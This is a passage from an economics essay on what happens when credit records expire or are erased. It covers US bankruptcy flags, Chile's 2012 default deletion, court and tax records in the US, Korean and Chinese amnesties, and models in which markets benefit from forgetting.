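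The hidden bankruptcy flag would have been quite useful to lenders for predicting missed payments. Over the next three years, 19.3 percent of people who had never gone bankrupt fell at least 30 days behind on a card. The rate was 5.2 percentage points higher for people with a hidden flag and the same credit score. For mortgages, the rate was nearly twice as high for people with a hidden flag, at about 23 percent compared with about 12 percent. Lenders who see only the clean file therefore underestimate the risk of the group as a whole, although most people in it did not fall behind.

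Musto argued that removing a flag makes people default more later, because they borrow more. The hidden-flag test supports a different finding, that people who have lost a flag are riskier than their new scores imply. This would be true even if the removal had not changed their behavior.

Employers seem to lose nothing by ignoring an old bankruptcy, at least on the measures Dobbie and colleagues used. They compared people who had started a new job in the same industry at similar pay. Three years later, those with and without a hidden flag were about equally likely to be in the same job and about equally likely to have any job, and their wages did not differ significantly. But these measures are crude. A bank that checks credit because it worries about theft could still want the information, since a few thefts would hardly change the averages.

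How employers use credit reports may also explain part of the result. Dobbie and colleagues cite a 2010 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management in which only 2 percent of the employers that ran credit checks did so at the first screening, and 58 percent after making an offer. Eighty percent of firms said they had hired somebody with bad credit information.

Cancelling debts appears to affect work much more than removing the record does. Dobbie and Song (2015), as described in the same paper, found that Chapter 13 protection raised employment by 6.8 percentage points and earnings by 25.1 percent over the next five years. Those estimates already include any harm from the new flag. The protection stops creditors from seizing part of a debtor's wages, which gives her a reason to keep working, whereas removing the flag seven years later doesn't change her take-home pay.

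### Why Swedish defaulters did better at work

Research from Sweden points the other way. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) studied people there who had defaulted on pawnshop loans, using a policy change that shortened how long credit reports listed defaults. According to Dobbie and colleagues, removing the record raised these borrowers' employment by about 3 percentage points and their earnings by about 7 percent over the following year. Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole (2021), in *The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Self-Employment and Entrepreneurship*, add that Swedes whose defaults stayed public for longer were more likely to be self-employed, perhaps because employers would not hire them.

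Dobbie and colleagues think the difference comes from how rare default is in Sweden. In surveys from just before or during the financial crisis, 0.6 percent of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and 0.7 percent on another loan, while 20.8 percent of American households were late on debt payments. An employer will probably think worse of an applicant who has defaulted if only one in a hundred applicants has done so than if twenty have. The surveys use slightly different definitions, but these are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

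The argument explains why Swedish employers might react more strongly, but it doesn't show whether they are right to. Finding out would require running the hidden-flag test on Swedish workers. If Swedes with a hidden default are as likely to keep their jobs as other workers, employers were turning away good workers by mistake, and expiry corrected this.

The records also differ in age. Swedish bureaus delete a default after three years, whereas the American flags were seven years old, and employers may care less about something that happened that long ago. In addition, a borrower who defaulted on a pawnshop loan did not pay, while one who completed a Chapter 13 plan repaid at least part of what she owed.

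Herkenhoff and colleagues suspect that the American result is partly an artefact. For the tax records, Dobbie and colleagues had to work out each removal date from the court filing, and bureaus sometimes remove flags earlier or later than they should. Wrong dates mix the periods before and after removal, which makes a real effect look smaller. But to hide an effect as large as the Swedish one, the errors would have to shrink it by more than four-fifths, even three years after removal. Dobbie and colleagues also checked the dates in their Equifax files and found that bureaus removed nearly all flags on time. Where the two American studies overlap, their estimates are compatible. It is probably the case that old bankruptcies matter little to American employers and that recent defaults mattered to Swedish ones.

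### What people do with the extra credit

Some borrowers build a business after the record is removed. Herkenhoff and colleagues linked credit reports to tax and employment records for three million Americans and compared what former bankrupts did before and after their bankruptcy flags came off. The number of self-employed people hardly changed, since some left self-employment for ordinary jobs while others entered it. However, self-employed people became more likely to hire their first employee. Those who owned a business with employees borrowed $40,000 more after the removal, a third more than the average in the sample. People who became self-employed after the removal borrowed $15,000 more than those who did so before, and earned about $1,000 a year more from the business.

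The $40,000 must come from a small group and from more than credit cards, because the average card limit in Dobbie and colleagues' sample rose by only $1,328. A shortage of credit looks like a better explanation for the borrowing than the two alternatives Herkenhoff and colleagues tested. One is that self-employed people borrow to get through bad months, but borrowing rose when business income rose. The other is that the most capable people wait for a clean file before they start, but people who entered self-employment after the removal had run earlier businesses about as profitably as those who entered before it. The flag therefore seems to have kept these people from useful borrowing.

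Poorer borrowers benefited less. A payday loan is a small cash loan, typically $25 to $300, that falls due in about two weeks and costs the equivalent of 300 to 600 percent interest a year. To see whether people stop taking these loans once they can get a credit card, Miller and Soo followed 30,246 users of payday loans and similar products whose Chapter 7 flag was removed between 2013 and 2017 (*Does Increasing Access to Formal Credit Reduce Payday Borrowing?*). They linked Experian's files to those of Clarity, a specialist bureau, because the standard bureaus don't record payday loans.

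Borrowers' credit scores rose by about 7 points and stayed up for four years. Their card limits rose by $63 immediately and by about $500, a quarter of their previous limits, after four years. But payday borrowing did not fall. Miller and Soo can rule out a drop of more than 4 percent, or about $1.23 a month, in the first year. Applications for payday loans went up slightly, and people borrowed more through online instalment loans, which are larger and often charge over 50 percent a year.

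Even people whose scores rose by 30 or 40 points kept taking payday loans, which suggests that the small size of the extra credit wasn't the reason. Miller and Soo found that lenders sent people slightly more offers of expensive loans once their flags were gone. They also suggest that some borrowers need cash for things that are hard to pay for with a card, such as rent or a debt to a relative. Removing the flags gave these borrowers access to more credit of every kind, including the expensive loans that regulators hoped they would give up.

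### Three cents on the dollar

*Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much less efficient expiry makes the market for car loans. In its model, lenders compete until they break even. When they can't see who has been bankrupt, they charge everybody a rate that covers the average cost, so safe borrowers pay too much and former bankrupts too little.

Removing flags mostly transfers money between borrowers. If it lowers the rate by Δr for a group that borrows an amount Q, the group gains roughly Q × Δr, and other borrowers pay for it through a higher rate. Mispricing also causes some waste. The lower rate brings in ΔQ of new loans that cost more to provide than they are worth to the people who take them, and the loss on these is about ½ × ΔQ × Δr. A similar loss arises when the higher rate deters safe borrowers who should have had a loan. Since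 ΔQ is itself proportional to Δr, halving the change in the rate halves the transfer but cuts the waste to a quarter. Hiding a fact that hardly affects the price therefore wastes little relative to the amount it transfers to the people concerned.

In TransUnion's files, removing the bankruptcy flag raised credit scores by 17 points and lowered the interest rate on new car loans by 0.226 percentage points, which saves about $23 in the first year on a $10,000 loan. Jansen and colleagues estimate that expiry transfers about $19 million a year to former bankrupts nationwide and wastes about $598,000, or roughly 3 cents per dollar transferred. They published a journal version of the work in 2025.

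So Musto was right about the direction, but in this market the loss is small. It might be larger for credit cards, because a card company, unlike a car lender, has no collateral to repossess and depends more on knowing whom it is lending to. If hiding the flag changes card rates by more than it changes car loan rates, the loss rises faster than the transfer. The method measures a loan's value by what the borrower is willing to pay for it. That is reasonable for somebody who needs a car to get to work, but more doubtful for the borrowers Miller and Soo studied, some of whom may be taking loans that leave them worse off.

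The 3-cent figure also depends on the assumptions that markets are competitive and that the lender doesn't attract riskier borrowers when it raises its rates. Jansen and colleagues found little sign of such adverse selection in car loans. They show how to adjust the method when either assumption fails, though the adjustment requires data on lenders' costs.

### People outside the comparison

All these studies compare former bankrupts with somebody else around a removal date, so they can't easily detect harm to people who never had a flag. Flags expire every month, so lenders already know that some clean files belong to former bankrupts and can charge everyone a little more to cover the risk. That extra charge doesn't change when a particular flag comes off, so a before-and-after comparison can't detect it. Jansen and colleagues include it only because their model requires lenders to break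 even. Observing it directly would require a sudden change in how much lenders can see about a large part of the population.

These studies also provide little evidence about very early expiry, because they measure what happens when a flag disappears after seven or ten years. If a bankruptcy disappeared from the record after one year, lenders would probably lose more useful information and borrowers would gain more.

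The studies also can't show how expiry affects the decision to default, because everybody who lost a flag in these samples had already defaulted, and people who filed under the same chapter expected, if they knew the rules, to wait equally long. Testing whether a shorter wait encourages default requires comparing people who faced different retention periods before they defaulted. The studies do show that the flag is a real penalty, which still reduces a typical filer's card credit by over $1,000 after seven years. Musto points out that the prospect of losing the flag could make a person in financial trouble readier to file, but could also lead her to use credit more carefully afterward, so that the rest of her file looks good when the flag disappears.

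Both effects depend on borrowers knowing the removal date. Miller and Soo cite survey evidence that borrowers don't expect the removal. But the number of mortgages rose almost as soon as the flags came off, and Dobbie and colleagues infer that people either know the date or apply often enough to find out quickly. If most people think a bankruptcy stays on file forever, expiry barely weakens deterrence, but it also gives them no reason to keep a clean record until the bankruptcy comes off.

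## Who gains and who loses when millions of records are erased at once?

In February 2012, credit bureaus in Chile had to stop showing the defaults of about 2.8 million people, roughly a fifth of the country's adults. Borrowers whose defaults disappeared got more credit. Borrowers with clean files who otherwise resembled them got less, and because this group was much larger, total borrowing fell. When American bureaus removed court and tax records in 2017, total credit hardly changed. South Korea and China have since erased millions of records for people who repaid what they owed, but their officials have announced results only for the people whose records were erased.

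### What Chile erased

Law 20,575 applied to anyone whose recorded defaults in December 2011 added up to less than 2.5 million pesos, about $5,000. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) report in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* that this covered 84 percent of bank borrowers in default. Debtors did not have to repay before their records were erased, so a person who still owed two million pesos now looked like someone who had never missed a payment on a credit bureau's report. Defaults after December 2011 went on file as usual.

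Press reports described the law as relief for people whom the February 2010 earthquake had pushed into debt, although total defaults had not risen afterward. Congress had passed a similar law in 2002.

Department stores are major lenders in Chile, with 14.7 million active credit cards at the end of 2011 in a country of about 17 million people. The bureaus recorded defaults on those cards, along with bounced cheques and unpaid utility bills. The banking regulator also told each bank what a borrower owed to other banks and whether she was behind, so the deletion hid only about 15 percent of the covered borrowers' overdue debt from banks. Department stores didn't get the regulator's information, so they could no longer see any of that debt.

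### How the cost reaches people who never defaulted

Suppose 100 people each want to borrow $1,000 for a year. They have similar incomes and debts, but 20 of them have a default on file. A quarter of those 20 will fail to repay, compared with 5 percent of the 80 with clean files. To keep things simple, assume that a lender loses the whole loan when someone fails to repay, has no other costs, and competes with other lenders until it just breaks even. If d is the risk of non-payment and r the interest rate, breaking even means

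(1 − d)(1 + r) = 1, so r = d / (1 − d)

A borrower with a clean file pays $53 in interest and one with a default pays $333. If the defaults disappear from the files, the lender can only charge for the average risk of 9 percent, so everyone pays $99. Each borrower with a default saves $234, and each borrower with a clean file pays $46 more.

Some people will change their minds about borrowing at that price. Suppose 20 people with clean files decide not to borrow, while 10 more people with defaults, who had found $333 too expensive, now decide to. The lender then has 90 customers instead of 100, their average risk is 11.7 percent, and the break-even interest rises to $132, which may drive away more of the safe borrowers. This process, called adverse selection, is how erasing records can reduce total lending even though it makes loans cheaper for the people it is meant to help.

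A richer applicant with a mortgage and a long history at her bank would hardly notice the erasure, since the bank can judge her risk without the credit bureau's records.

### Winners, losers and the people in between

Liberman and colleagues used monthly files on 5.6 million bank borrowers to find the Chileans in the position of those 80 people. They couldn't see the banks' scoring models, so they built a substitute to predict who would fall further behind on bank debt in the next six months. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each sorting borrowers by a random selection of facts about them. They ran it once with the bureau's default records and once without.

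For people with a clean file, leaving out the records raised the predicted risk in 89 percent of cases, and by 29 percent on average. For people with a default, it lowered the predicted risk in 95 percent of cases, and by 32 percent on average. The economists then compared three groups: people whose predicted risk rose by at least 15 percent, those whose risk fell by at least 15 percent, and everyone in between. They sorted earlier cohorts the same way, as if the deletion had happened then, and found that borrowing in the three groups had moved in parallel during the year before the law. The table shows how new consumer borrowing from banks changed in the six months after the law, relative to the middle group.

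| Predicted risk once the records are gone | People | Earlier borrowing per person | Change per person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher by 15% or more | 2.1 million | 215,000 pesos | −14,000 (−6.4%) | −30 billion |
| Lower by 15% or more | 608,000 | 141,000 pesos | +17,000 (+11.8%) | +10 billion |

The net loss was about 20 billion pesos ($40 million), or 3.5 percent of what the two groups borrowed. A simpler comparison would not have shown this loss. Borrowing by people with defaults rose by 46 percent relative to people without, but part of that gap opened because the people without defaults were borrowing less.

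Small loans also became more expensive. Their median interest rate was 26 percent before the deletion, rose by 5.3 percentage points after it, and reached almost 35 percent by the fourth quarter. Rates on large loans did not change, so a general rise in banks' costs is an unlikely explanation. Most new borrowers had no defaults, so the median mostly reflects what people with clean files paid.

The biggest losers and the biggest winners were both mostly poor. Only about a quarter of each group came from well-off backgrounds, compared with over 60 percent of those whose predicted risk rose slightly. Apart from the default itself, the two groups looked much the same to a lender. The law therefore took credit from some poor borrowers and gave a smaller amount to others.

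Liberman and colleagues also simulated two deletions that Chile did not try. Hiding defaults on bank loans as well would have cut borrowing by 42 billion pesos, about twice as much as the real law did. Hiding borrowers' gender would have left total borrowing about the same but raised women's predicted risk, presumably because women there repay more reliably than men with similar files.

### How far to trust the loss

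The estimate assumes that the deletion did not affect the middle group. Liberman and colleagues checked this by comparing people whose defaults were within 250,000 pesos of the legal limit. The bureaus hid defaults just under the limit and kept showing those just over it. In the middle group, people on both sides of the limit borrowed the same amount. Among people whose predicted risk fell, those just under the limit borrowed about 26,000 pesos more than those just over it.

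That check is reassuring, but everyone near the limit was in default, so it can't cover people in the middle group who had clean files. If banks shifted credit toward customers with clean files whose risk they could still judge, the true loss was smaller than 3.5 percent. The figure also leaves out department stores, which lost more information than the banks. Only totals exist for store cards, and these show no sudden change when the records disappeared.

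Liberman and colleagues also estimate the loss in economic value. Adverse selection prevents some worthwhile loans even when lenders see every record, and they calculate that the deletion increased this loss by 66 percent. This result is weaker than the one on borrowing because it depends on how average default rates change as borrowers enter and leave the market, and their estimates of that change are statistically indistinguishable from zero. It also depends on how much banks charge above cost. The loss disappears if banks had been charging safe borrowers 50 percent above cost and risky ones 100 percent.

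Jansen and colleagues found a much smaller loss in American car loans, about 3 cents per dollar transferred. But the flags in their study were years old and barely affected prices, whereas some of the defaults Chile hid were only weeks old.

Liberman and colleagues point out that their calculation also leaves out two kinds of benefit. One is insurance. A borrower who knows she might lose her job or fall ill could be willing to pay a little more for every loan if a default would not then shut her out of the market. The other is work, which Swedish defaulters found more of once their records were gone. Liberman and colleagues suggest treating the loss they measured as what is given up for these benefits. But a surprise amnesty is worth little as insurance unless borrowers come to expect more amnesties, which could make them less careful about repaying.

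### A narrower deletion that helped

In 2010, two years before Law 20,575, Chile passed a narrower law that deleted records of overdue debts for people who had recently become unemployed. Madeira, in *The impact of information laws on consumer credit access*, found that the 2010 law increased access to loans, total credit and welfare, and that Law 20,575 reduced all three. A third law, passed in 2011, stopped credit scores from counting how often lenders had looked up a borrower, and made little difference to welfare.

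Madeira's explanation is moral hazard. In economic theory, hiding information can do good as long as borrowers don't respond by taking less care to repay. Few people would give up their job to get a clean credit file, so the 2010 law gave borrowers little reason to behave differently. Eligibility under the 2012 law depended only on how much a person owed, which borrowers can control more easily.

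The 2012 law covered only defaults already on file, so it can't have encouraged those defaults. It could have weakened discipline only afterward, if borrowers who had seen two deletions in ten years began to expect a third. The adverse selection that Liberman and colleagues describe can also explain the difference between the laws, and it doesn't require anyone to change their behavior. The 2010 law covered a narrower group, so lenders had less extra risk to spread over other borrowers. A default that follows a job loss may also be a poor predictor of repayment once the borrower is working again, in which case lenders lost little by not seeing it.

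Both explanations are reasons to delete defaults by their cause rather than their size. Such a law could clear a card default caused by a month in hospital without clearing the file of someone who never meant to pay. It would require proof of the cause, which is easier to get for unemployment or a hospital stay than for most other misfortunes.

### Court and tax records in the United States

In 2017 American credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies, mainly civil judgments and tax liens, from consumers' files, although the law would have let them keep showing these records for years. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* followed both the people whose records were removed and the people who had none.

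A year later, people whose adverse records had been erased were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6 percent, so they used about the same share of their available card credit as before.

Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted from those in parts of the market where such records were common to those in parts where they were rare. As in Chile, borrowers with clean records lost credit because they resembled people whose records had been erased. Total credit did not change significantly, but it rose for people with low scores and in areas with a high share of African Americans. In both groups, people whose records were erased gained more credit than the others lost.

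The reason poorer borrowers gained in the United States but lost in Chile is uncertain. American lenders could still see each applicant's loans, late payments and bankruptcies, so they lost fairly little information when a court judgment was removed. Chilean stores could no longer see any default below the limit. If this explains the difference, the harm from an erasure depends more on how well lenders can manage without the records than on how many people it covers.

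### Korea's amnesty for people who repaid

South Korea's 2025 erasure, unlike Chile's, applied only to debtors who repaid by the end of the year. Lenders therefore lost less information. They could no longer see that someone had paid late, but they could still see who had not repaid. They did lose something useful, because someone who has paid a debt late is still riskier than someone who has always paid on time.

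Asia Business Daily reports that among the roughly 2.93 million beneficiaries, the average credit score rose by 29 points for individuals, 37 for those in their twenties or younger, and 45 for sole proprietors. About 110,000 individuals took out a new bank loan and 38,000 got a new credit card. Of the sole proprietors with eligible debts, 47 percent had repaid in time to qualify, compared with 87 percent of individuals.

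Deleting adverse records raises a borrower's credit score, so the higher scores show that the erasure worked as designed, but not that the borrowers had become safer. The new loans are more informative, but only about 4 percent of individual beneficiaries received one, and some of them would have found a loan anyway. The announced results also omit how many beneficiaries fell behind again and whether banks raised rates for customers who had always paid on time.

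An Asia Business Daily opinion column, *From a Nation That Erases Delinquencies to One That Remembers Diligence*, objects that the condition applied to each loan separately. Someone with five overdue loans could repay one and have that record deleted while still owing on the other four. By the column's figures, the beneficiaries owed 163 trillion won in total and had repaid 23 trillion. Much of the rest may be ordinary debt that is not overdue, in which case the comparison overstates the problem. But the column also says that people repaid card companies and private lenders first because those debts affect credit scores most. If so, some debtors chose which debts to repay based on the effect on their scores.

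### China's amnesty for small debts

The People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, announced a similar scheme on December 22, 2025. Its *Q&As on the Notice of the People's Bank of China on Arrangements* sets out the conditions. The scheme covered overdue items on personal debts in the central bank's credit database, if each item dated from 2020 to 2025 and was no larger than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). Debtors had to repay in full by March 31, 2026, but did not need to apply. The database then listed the item's status as "normal" and the overdue amount as zero, so to a lender reading the report, the debtor appears to have paid on time.

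China's limit applied to each overdue item, whereas Chile's applied to a person's total defaults. A borrower with many small overdue items could therefore clear them all. Without the scheme, an overdue payment stays on a Chinese credit report for five years after the debtor settles it.

The newspaper 浙江法治报 (2025) gives the example of a Mr Li in Beijing, who fell behind on his credit card payments in 2021 when his shop had to close for a time. He later paid off the card but still could not get a mortgage. Zou Lan, a deputy governor of the central bank, argued that removing such records would give a more accurate picture of people's creditworthiness.

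In Chile, predictions became less accurate after the records were erased. Zou could still be right about Mr Li, since a bank may learn little about how he pays in normal times from a payment he missed during a forced closure. But the scheme covered debts that fell overdue as late as December 2025, three years after China had lifted most of its pandemic restrictions, and borrowers did not have to show that the pandemic was the cause. It must have hidden many missed payments that would have helped banks judge who was likely to repay.

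Officials in Beijing had counted more than a million cases there by April 2026 and said the beneficiaries had regained over 10 billion yuan of credit, according to *In the Beijing area, over one million entities have successfully eliminated their …* (2026). That is roughly 10,000 yuan a case. One person can account for several cases, and the credit total doesn't separate new lending from loans banks would have made anyway. In Shanghai, a central bank official described positive results but gave no number, according to 第一财经's *守护信用 共赢未来* (2026).

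Loan brokers quickly saw an opportunity. A broker in Wuhan told 中国证券报 (2026) that she reads clients' credit reports for free and tells them their records are now clean. She said many had not come for a loan but often decided they needed money after the conversation. She also urged them to apply soon, while rates were low. Miller and Soo saw a milder form of this after American bankruptcy flags were removed. 环球网's *4%债务抽成“代清逾期”“修复信用”* found that other firms offered to repair credit records for 4 or 5 percent of a client's total debt. The central bank warned that anyone who charges for the official scheme is a fraudster.

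### When one-off amnesties keep coming

Korea's 2025 amnesty was at least its fifth since 2000, although the Financial Services Commission called it a one-off. When the commission's chairman asked lenders for an amnesty in January 2024, he cited those of January 2000, May 2001 and August 2021 as precedents (Financial Services Commission, 2024). The 2021 and 2024 amnesties covered debts of up to 20 million won, and the 2025 amnesty raised the limit to 50 million.

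Suppose a Korean borrower has just repaid a late debt, which the bureaus may show for five more years, and suppose that at the end of each year there is a probability q of an amnesty that covers it. The number of years for which she can expect the record to stay visible is

1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + (1 − q)⁴

Without amnesties this is 5 years. Five amnesties in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025 suggest a q of about one fifth, which gives 3.4 years. Someone who looks only at the four years after August 2021, when there were two more, might put q at one half, which gives 1.9 years. Once people expect amnesties, the effect is like that of a shorter retention period of unknown length.

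Critics argue that this teaches people to hold out for the next rescue. Asia Business Daily's column adds that lenders will raise rates and lend less, at the expense of people who pay on time. Officials reply that only people who repay can benefit. A commission official justified the higher limit by citing the long aftermath of the pandemic and high interest rates (Asia Business Daily, *Lee Jaemyung Administration Grants Credit Amnesty to 3.24 Million*, 2025). President Lee Jae-myung said that a single late payment, perhaps after an illness or an accident, should not hold a person back for life (김, *李대통령 "한번 연체가 평생 발목 잡아선 안돼⋯재기의 길 넓히겠다"*, 2026). In China, Zou defended the limits on date and amount as keeping the credit system binding on those who have not paid or who owe more (贺, *央行发布一次性信用修复政策 个人“免申即享”*, 2025).

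The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. A borrower first decides how hard to try to avoid falling behind, and once she is behind, she decides whether to catch up. The repayment condition improves the second decision, because paying now gets her a clean file at the next amnesty. It doesn't help with the first, because a late payment harms her less if the record of it is likely to disappear early. Oddly, both schemes also covered defaults that happened shortly after the announcements. Korea announced its scheme on August 11 and covered debts that fell overdue until the end of that month, and China's scheme covered defaults for nine days after its announcement. Few people can have taken advantage of this.

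About 1.23 million people and sole proprietors benefited from two Korean credit amnesties, according to *신용사면 123만명 ‘반복 수혜’⋯20여 년 전에도 되풀이된 연체 지우기* (연, 2026). They make up 43 percent of the roughly 2.86 million who benefited in 2024. The authorities find it hard to say how many have benefited three times.

The 43 percent can include people who did not default again. The 2024 amnesty covered debts that fell overdue between September 2021 and January 2024, and the 2025 amnesty covered that whole period again with a higher limit. A shopkeeper who fell behind on two loans in 2022 could have had the smaller one erased in 2024 and the larger one in 2025 without missing a payment between the two amnesties. Others did default again, and some of them would have done so without any amnesty.

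Another group fits the critics' account better. About 413,000 individuals and 50,000 sole proprietors did not repay in time to have their records erased in 2021 or 2024, but had them erased in 2025. Most were probably short of money rather than waiting for a better offer. Whatever their reasons, missing the deadline only delayed the erasure, which could lead other debtors to expect the same.

In Chile, the number of people with a recorded default was almost back to its old level three years after the deletion, and still rising. Many of those whose records had been deleted had defaulted on something new. For them the relief was temporary, and a government under the same pressure would soon have had a similar number of voters to relieve. This does not prove that the deletion made people careless, because new defaults would have refilled the register anyway.

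The Korean limit of 50 million won would allow a better test of the critics' claim. Researchers could compare borrowers who owe slightly less than the limit with those who owe slightly more, to see whether those under it become more likely to fall behind as the next amnesty approaches. If they do, a permanent rule would be safer than another surprise amnesty. The German code's shorter period for quick payers is such a rule. It gives debtors a reason to catch up, and lenders know about it before they set their rates.

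## Can a market work better when it forgets?

Seeing more records can leave a whole market worse off, because records affect how hard borrowers try and who gets the chance to show that they have improved. It should never hurt a single lender deciding on a single loan, who can ignore any record that isn't useful. In one economic model, a market does better when some defaults are erased. In another, trade stops altogether when all past records stay visible. But keeping records only briefly can also do harm, and in a third model it lets a seller cheat again and again.

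### Borrowers who fail even when they try

Elul and Gottardi model borrowers who need a loan of 1 in every period to run a small business. If the business succeeds that period, it yields R. If it fails, it yields nothing, so the borrower defaults and the lender cancels the debt. Safe borrowers always succeed. Risky borrowers succeed with probability πh if they work hard, which costs them c, and with a lower probability πl if they don't. Borrowers never change type. Lenders see credit files but not types or effort, and they compete until they break even.

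Because safe borrowers never fail, a single recorded default proves that a borrower is risky. A numerical example from the paper shows why nobody lends to her afterwards. A loan of 1 funds a project that returns 3 (R) if it succeeds. The probability of success is 0.43 (πh) if she works hard and 0.3333 (πl) if she doesn't, and working hard costs her 0.15 (c). Even if she works hard, a lender has to charge 1/0.43, or about 2.33, to break even, which leaves her about 0.67 when she succeeds. Hard work raises her chance of success by 9.67 percentage points, so it earns her about 0.065 on average, less than the 0.15 it costs. She therefore won't work hard, and the lender would then get back slightly less than the loan of 1 on average, even by taking the full 3 whenever she succeeds. She can't restore her reputation either, since everyone already knows her type. Yet if she did work hard, each loan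 would produce an average surplus of 0.14 (0.43 × 3, minus the loan of 1 and the effort cost of 0.15).

Forgiving the debt doesn't solve this, because the lender has already forgiven it. The record keeps her out. Elul and Gottardi therefore let the credit bureau drop each default with probability q, which leaves the file as it was before the loan. Lenders then can't distinguish her from borrowers who have never failed, some of whom are safe, so they charge her less. She works hard if

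c / (πh − πl) ≤ R − r + β(V⁺ − qV)

Here r is the repayment the lender asks for and β is the discount factor. V is what the borrower expects to earn from future loans with her present file, and V⁺ is what she expects to earn after one more success. The left side is the cost of effort per unit of extra success probability. The right side is how much better off she is if she succeeds than if she fails.

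A higher q makes the right side smaller. She loses less by failing if the failure might be erased from her record, so she has less reason to work hard before she defaults. After a default, forgetting gives her more reason to work, because without it she gets no loan and has nothing to work for. Once her default is forgotten, she borrows at a lower r, keeps more of what she earns, and again has a reputation to lose.

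### How much to forget

Elul and Gottardi find that the gain after a default outweighs the loss before it, so that some forgetting is best, if the cost of effort is low enough, the average borrower is not too risky, lazy borrowers do not waste too much money, and borrowers are patient. Patience matters because risky borrowers tend to be lazy at first and work hard only once they have built up a good file, so the benefits of keeping them in the market arrive late. In the example, with the other numbers unchanged, some forgetting always helps if effort costs less than about 0.095 and never helps if it costs more than about 0.283.

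At the example's cost of 0.15, the result also depends on how many borrowers are safe. Suppose 5 percent of newcomers are safe. If the bureau records every default, a risky borrower is lazy on her first loan and works hard after one success, but her first failure ends her borrowing. The best policy has a q of 0.635, so nearly two in three defaults leave no record. Some people with blank files have therefore failed before. The chance that a borrower with a blank file is safe falls from 5 percent to 2.9 percent, and a risky borrower now needs two successes before she starts to work hard. The economy still gains, because fewer failures end in exclusion.

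Real bureaus delete defaults after a fixed time, not at random. Elul and Gottardi show that deletion after τ periods weakens effort about as much as a q of β^τ. With their β of 0.95, a q of 0.635 corresponds to roughly nine periods. If a period is a year, this falls between the American limits of seven and ten years, but only by coincidence, because the numbers in the example are not estimates. The numbers also make forgetting look better, because a lazy borrower's project returns 0.9999 on average for every 1 lent, so extra periods of laziness lose almost nothing.

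Much of the result depends on borrowers' luck. If hard work guaranteed success, only lazy borrowers would default, and forgetting would never help. The model also assumes that safe borrowers need no encouragement. If they too could slack, the higher rate they pay for sharing a pool with risky borrowers would weaken their effort. Forgetting works in this model partly because safe borrowers subsidize risky ones, which gives the risky ones a reason to try. Opponents of deletion complained about this subsidy in Congress.

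In the model, the best policy is sometimes to keep no record of defaults. This happens in the example if two-thirds of newcomers are safe, because the low interest rate is then enough to make everyone work hard. Elul and Gottardi regard such cases as extreme, and outside them a bureau that reports some defaults is better than no bureau.

### Sellers who change

In Elul and Gottardi's model, nobody changes type, so an old default is as informative as a new one. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2024) studies a market where quality changes over time. Buyers learn whether a seller is good only after buying from her, and then they leave truthful feedback. The basic model does not include seller effort. The sellers can also represent borrowers, with lenders as the buyers.

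A simple monthly version shows what happens if nobody ever deletes the feedback. Let a be the chance that a bad seller turns good in a given month, and b the chance that a good one turns bad. In the long run, a share p* = a/(a + b) of sellers is good. If a buyer finds that a seller is bad, the chance that she is good t months later is

p(t) = p*(1 − (1 − a − b)^t)

Suppose a is 0.08 and b is 0.12, so that p* is 40 percent. The item costs the seller 100. It is worth 200 to the buyer if the seller is good and nothing if she is bad, so buyers will pay at least 100 only if they think she is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Five months after a bad sale, the chance that she is good is 27 percent, and after ten months it is 36 percent. It never rises above 40 percent, so nobody buys from her again.

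Every good seller turns bad sooner or later, makes one more sale, and gets the record that shuts her out. Even if all sellers were good at the start and sold once a month, fewer than 5 percent would still be trading after two years. A good record doesn't protect a seller who takes a break either. After nine months without a sale, her chance of still being good has fallen below the 50 percent that buyers require, and it keeps falling towards 40 percent. Newcomers can't keep the market going unless they are better than average. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo prove more generally that if the average seller is not worth buying from, unlimited records eventually end almost all trade.

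Suppose a platform records only bad sales and deletes each record after a while. All sellers without a visible record look alike, and each sells once a month if buyers trust the group. If a seller can sell again T months after a bad sale, the share of good sellers in this group settles at p(T)/(p(T) + b). The table shows the results for several values of T. The last column is the value of the items sold minus their cost, averaged over all sellers, including those who are shut out.

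| Months from a bad sale to the next sale | Chance that the seller is good by then | Good sellers among blank files | Sellers who trade each month | Net gain per seller per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no record) | 8% | 40% | None | 0 |
| 2 | 14% | 55% | 69% | 6 |
| 6 | 30% | 71% | 41% | 17 |
| 20 | 40% | 77% | 18% | 10 |
| Never sells again | – | – | None in the long run | 0 |

If records disappear too soon, the group contains too many bad sellers and buyers stay away. If records last too long, the group is excellent but small, because many sellers who have turned good are still waiting for their records to expire. In this example, six months is best.

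A seller who returns after six months is only 30 percent likely to be good, so a buyer who knew her history would refuse to buy from her. Letting her back in is still worthwhile. If she is good, she will stay good for about eight months on average and add 100 to the total each month. If she is bad, one buyer gets a worthless item and his feedback gets her removed again. That feedback helps every later buyer, but with full records no single buyer would pay to produce it. Deletion solves this by preventing buyers from seeing which sellers are risky. Buyers pay 142 for an item from anyone with a blank file, and so break even on average. Good sellers bear the cost, since a seller could charge 176 if buyers could see that she made a good sale last month.

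### Why good records have to go sooner

If the platform showed that good sale, the market would die out as it does with full records, even though showing the sale may seem fairer. Good sellers would no longer have blank files, so the only sellers who did would be those returning after a bad sale, and at most 40 percent of them are good. Buyers would avoid them, so nobody who had ever had a bad record could return.

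In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's own model, sellers trade at irregular intervals. Some good ones therefore have no recent sale to show, and the market can tolerate good records if they are short. The working version of 2021 gives the exact limits. If sellers change type only very rarely, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that trade survives when

(1 + mT₋)e^(−mT₊) ≥ (1 − µ) / (µ(θ − 1))

where m is the average number of sales a seller can make per month, T₋ and T₊ are the lengths of bad and good records, µ is the share of good sellers, and θ is the value of a good item divided by its cost. Take one sale a month, 40 percent good sellers and a θ of 2. If the platform keeps bad records for 6 months, it can keep good ones for at most 1.5. Extending the bad records to 20 months raises that limit only to 2.6. Good records do more damage per month because they renew themselves. A bad record stops a seller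 from trading until it expires, whereas a good one wins her new sales, and those bring new good records.

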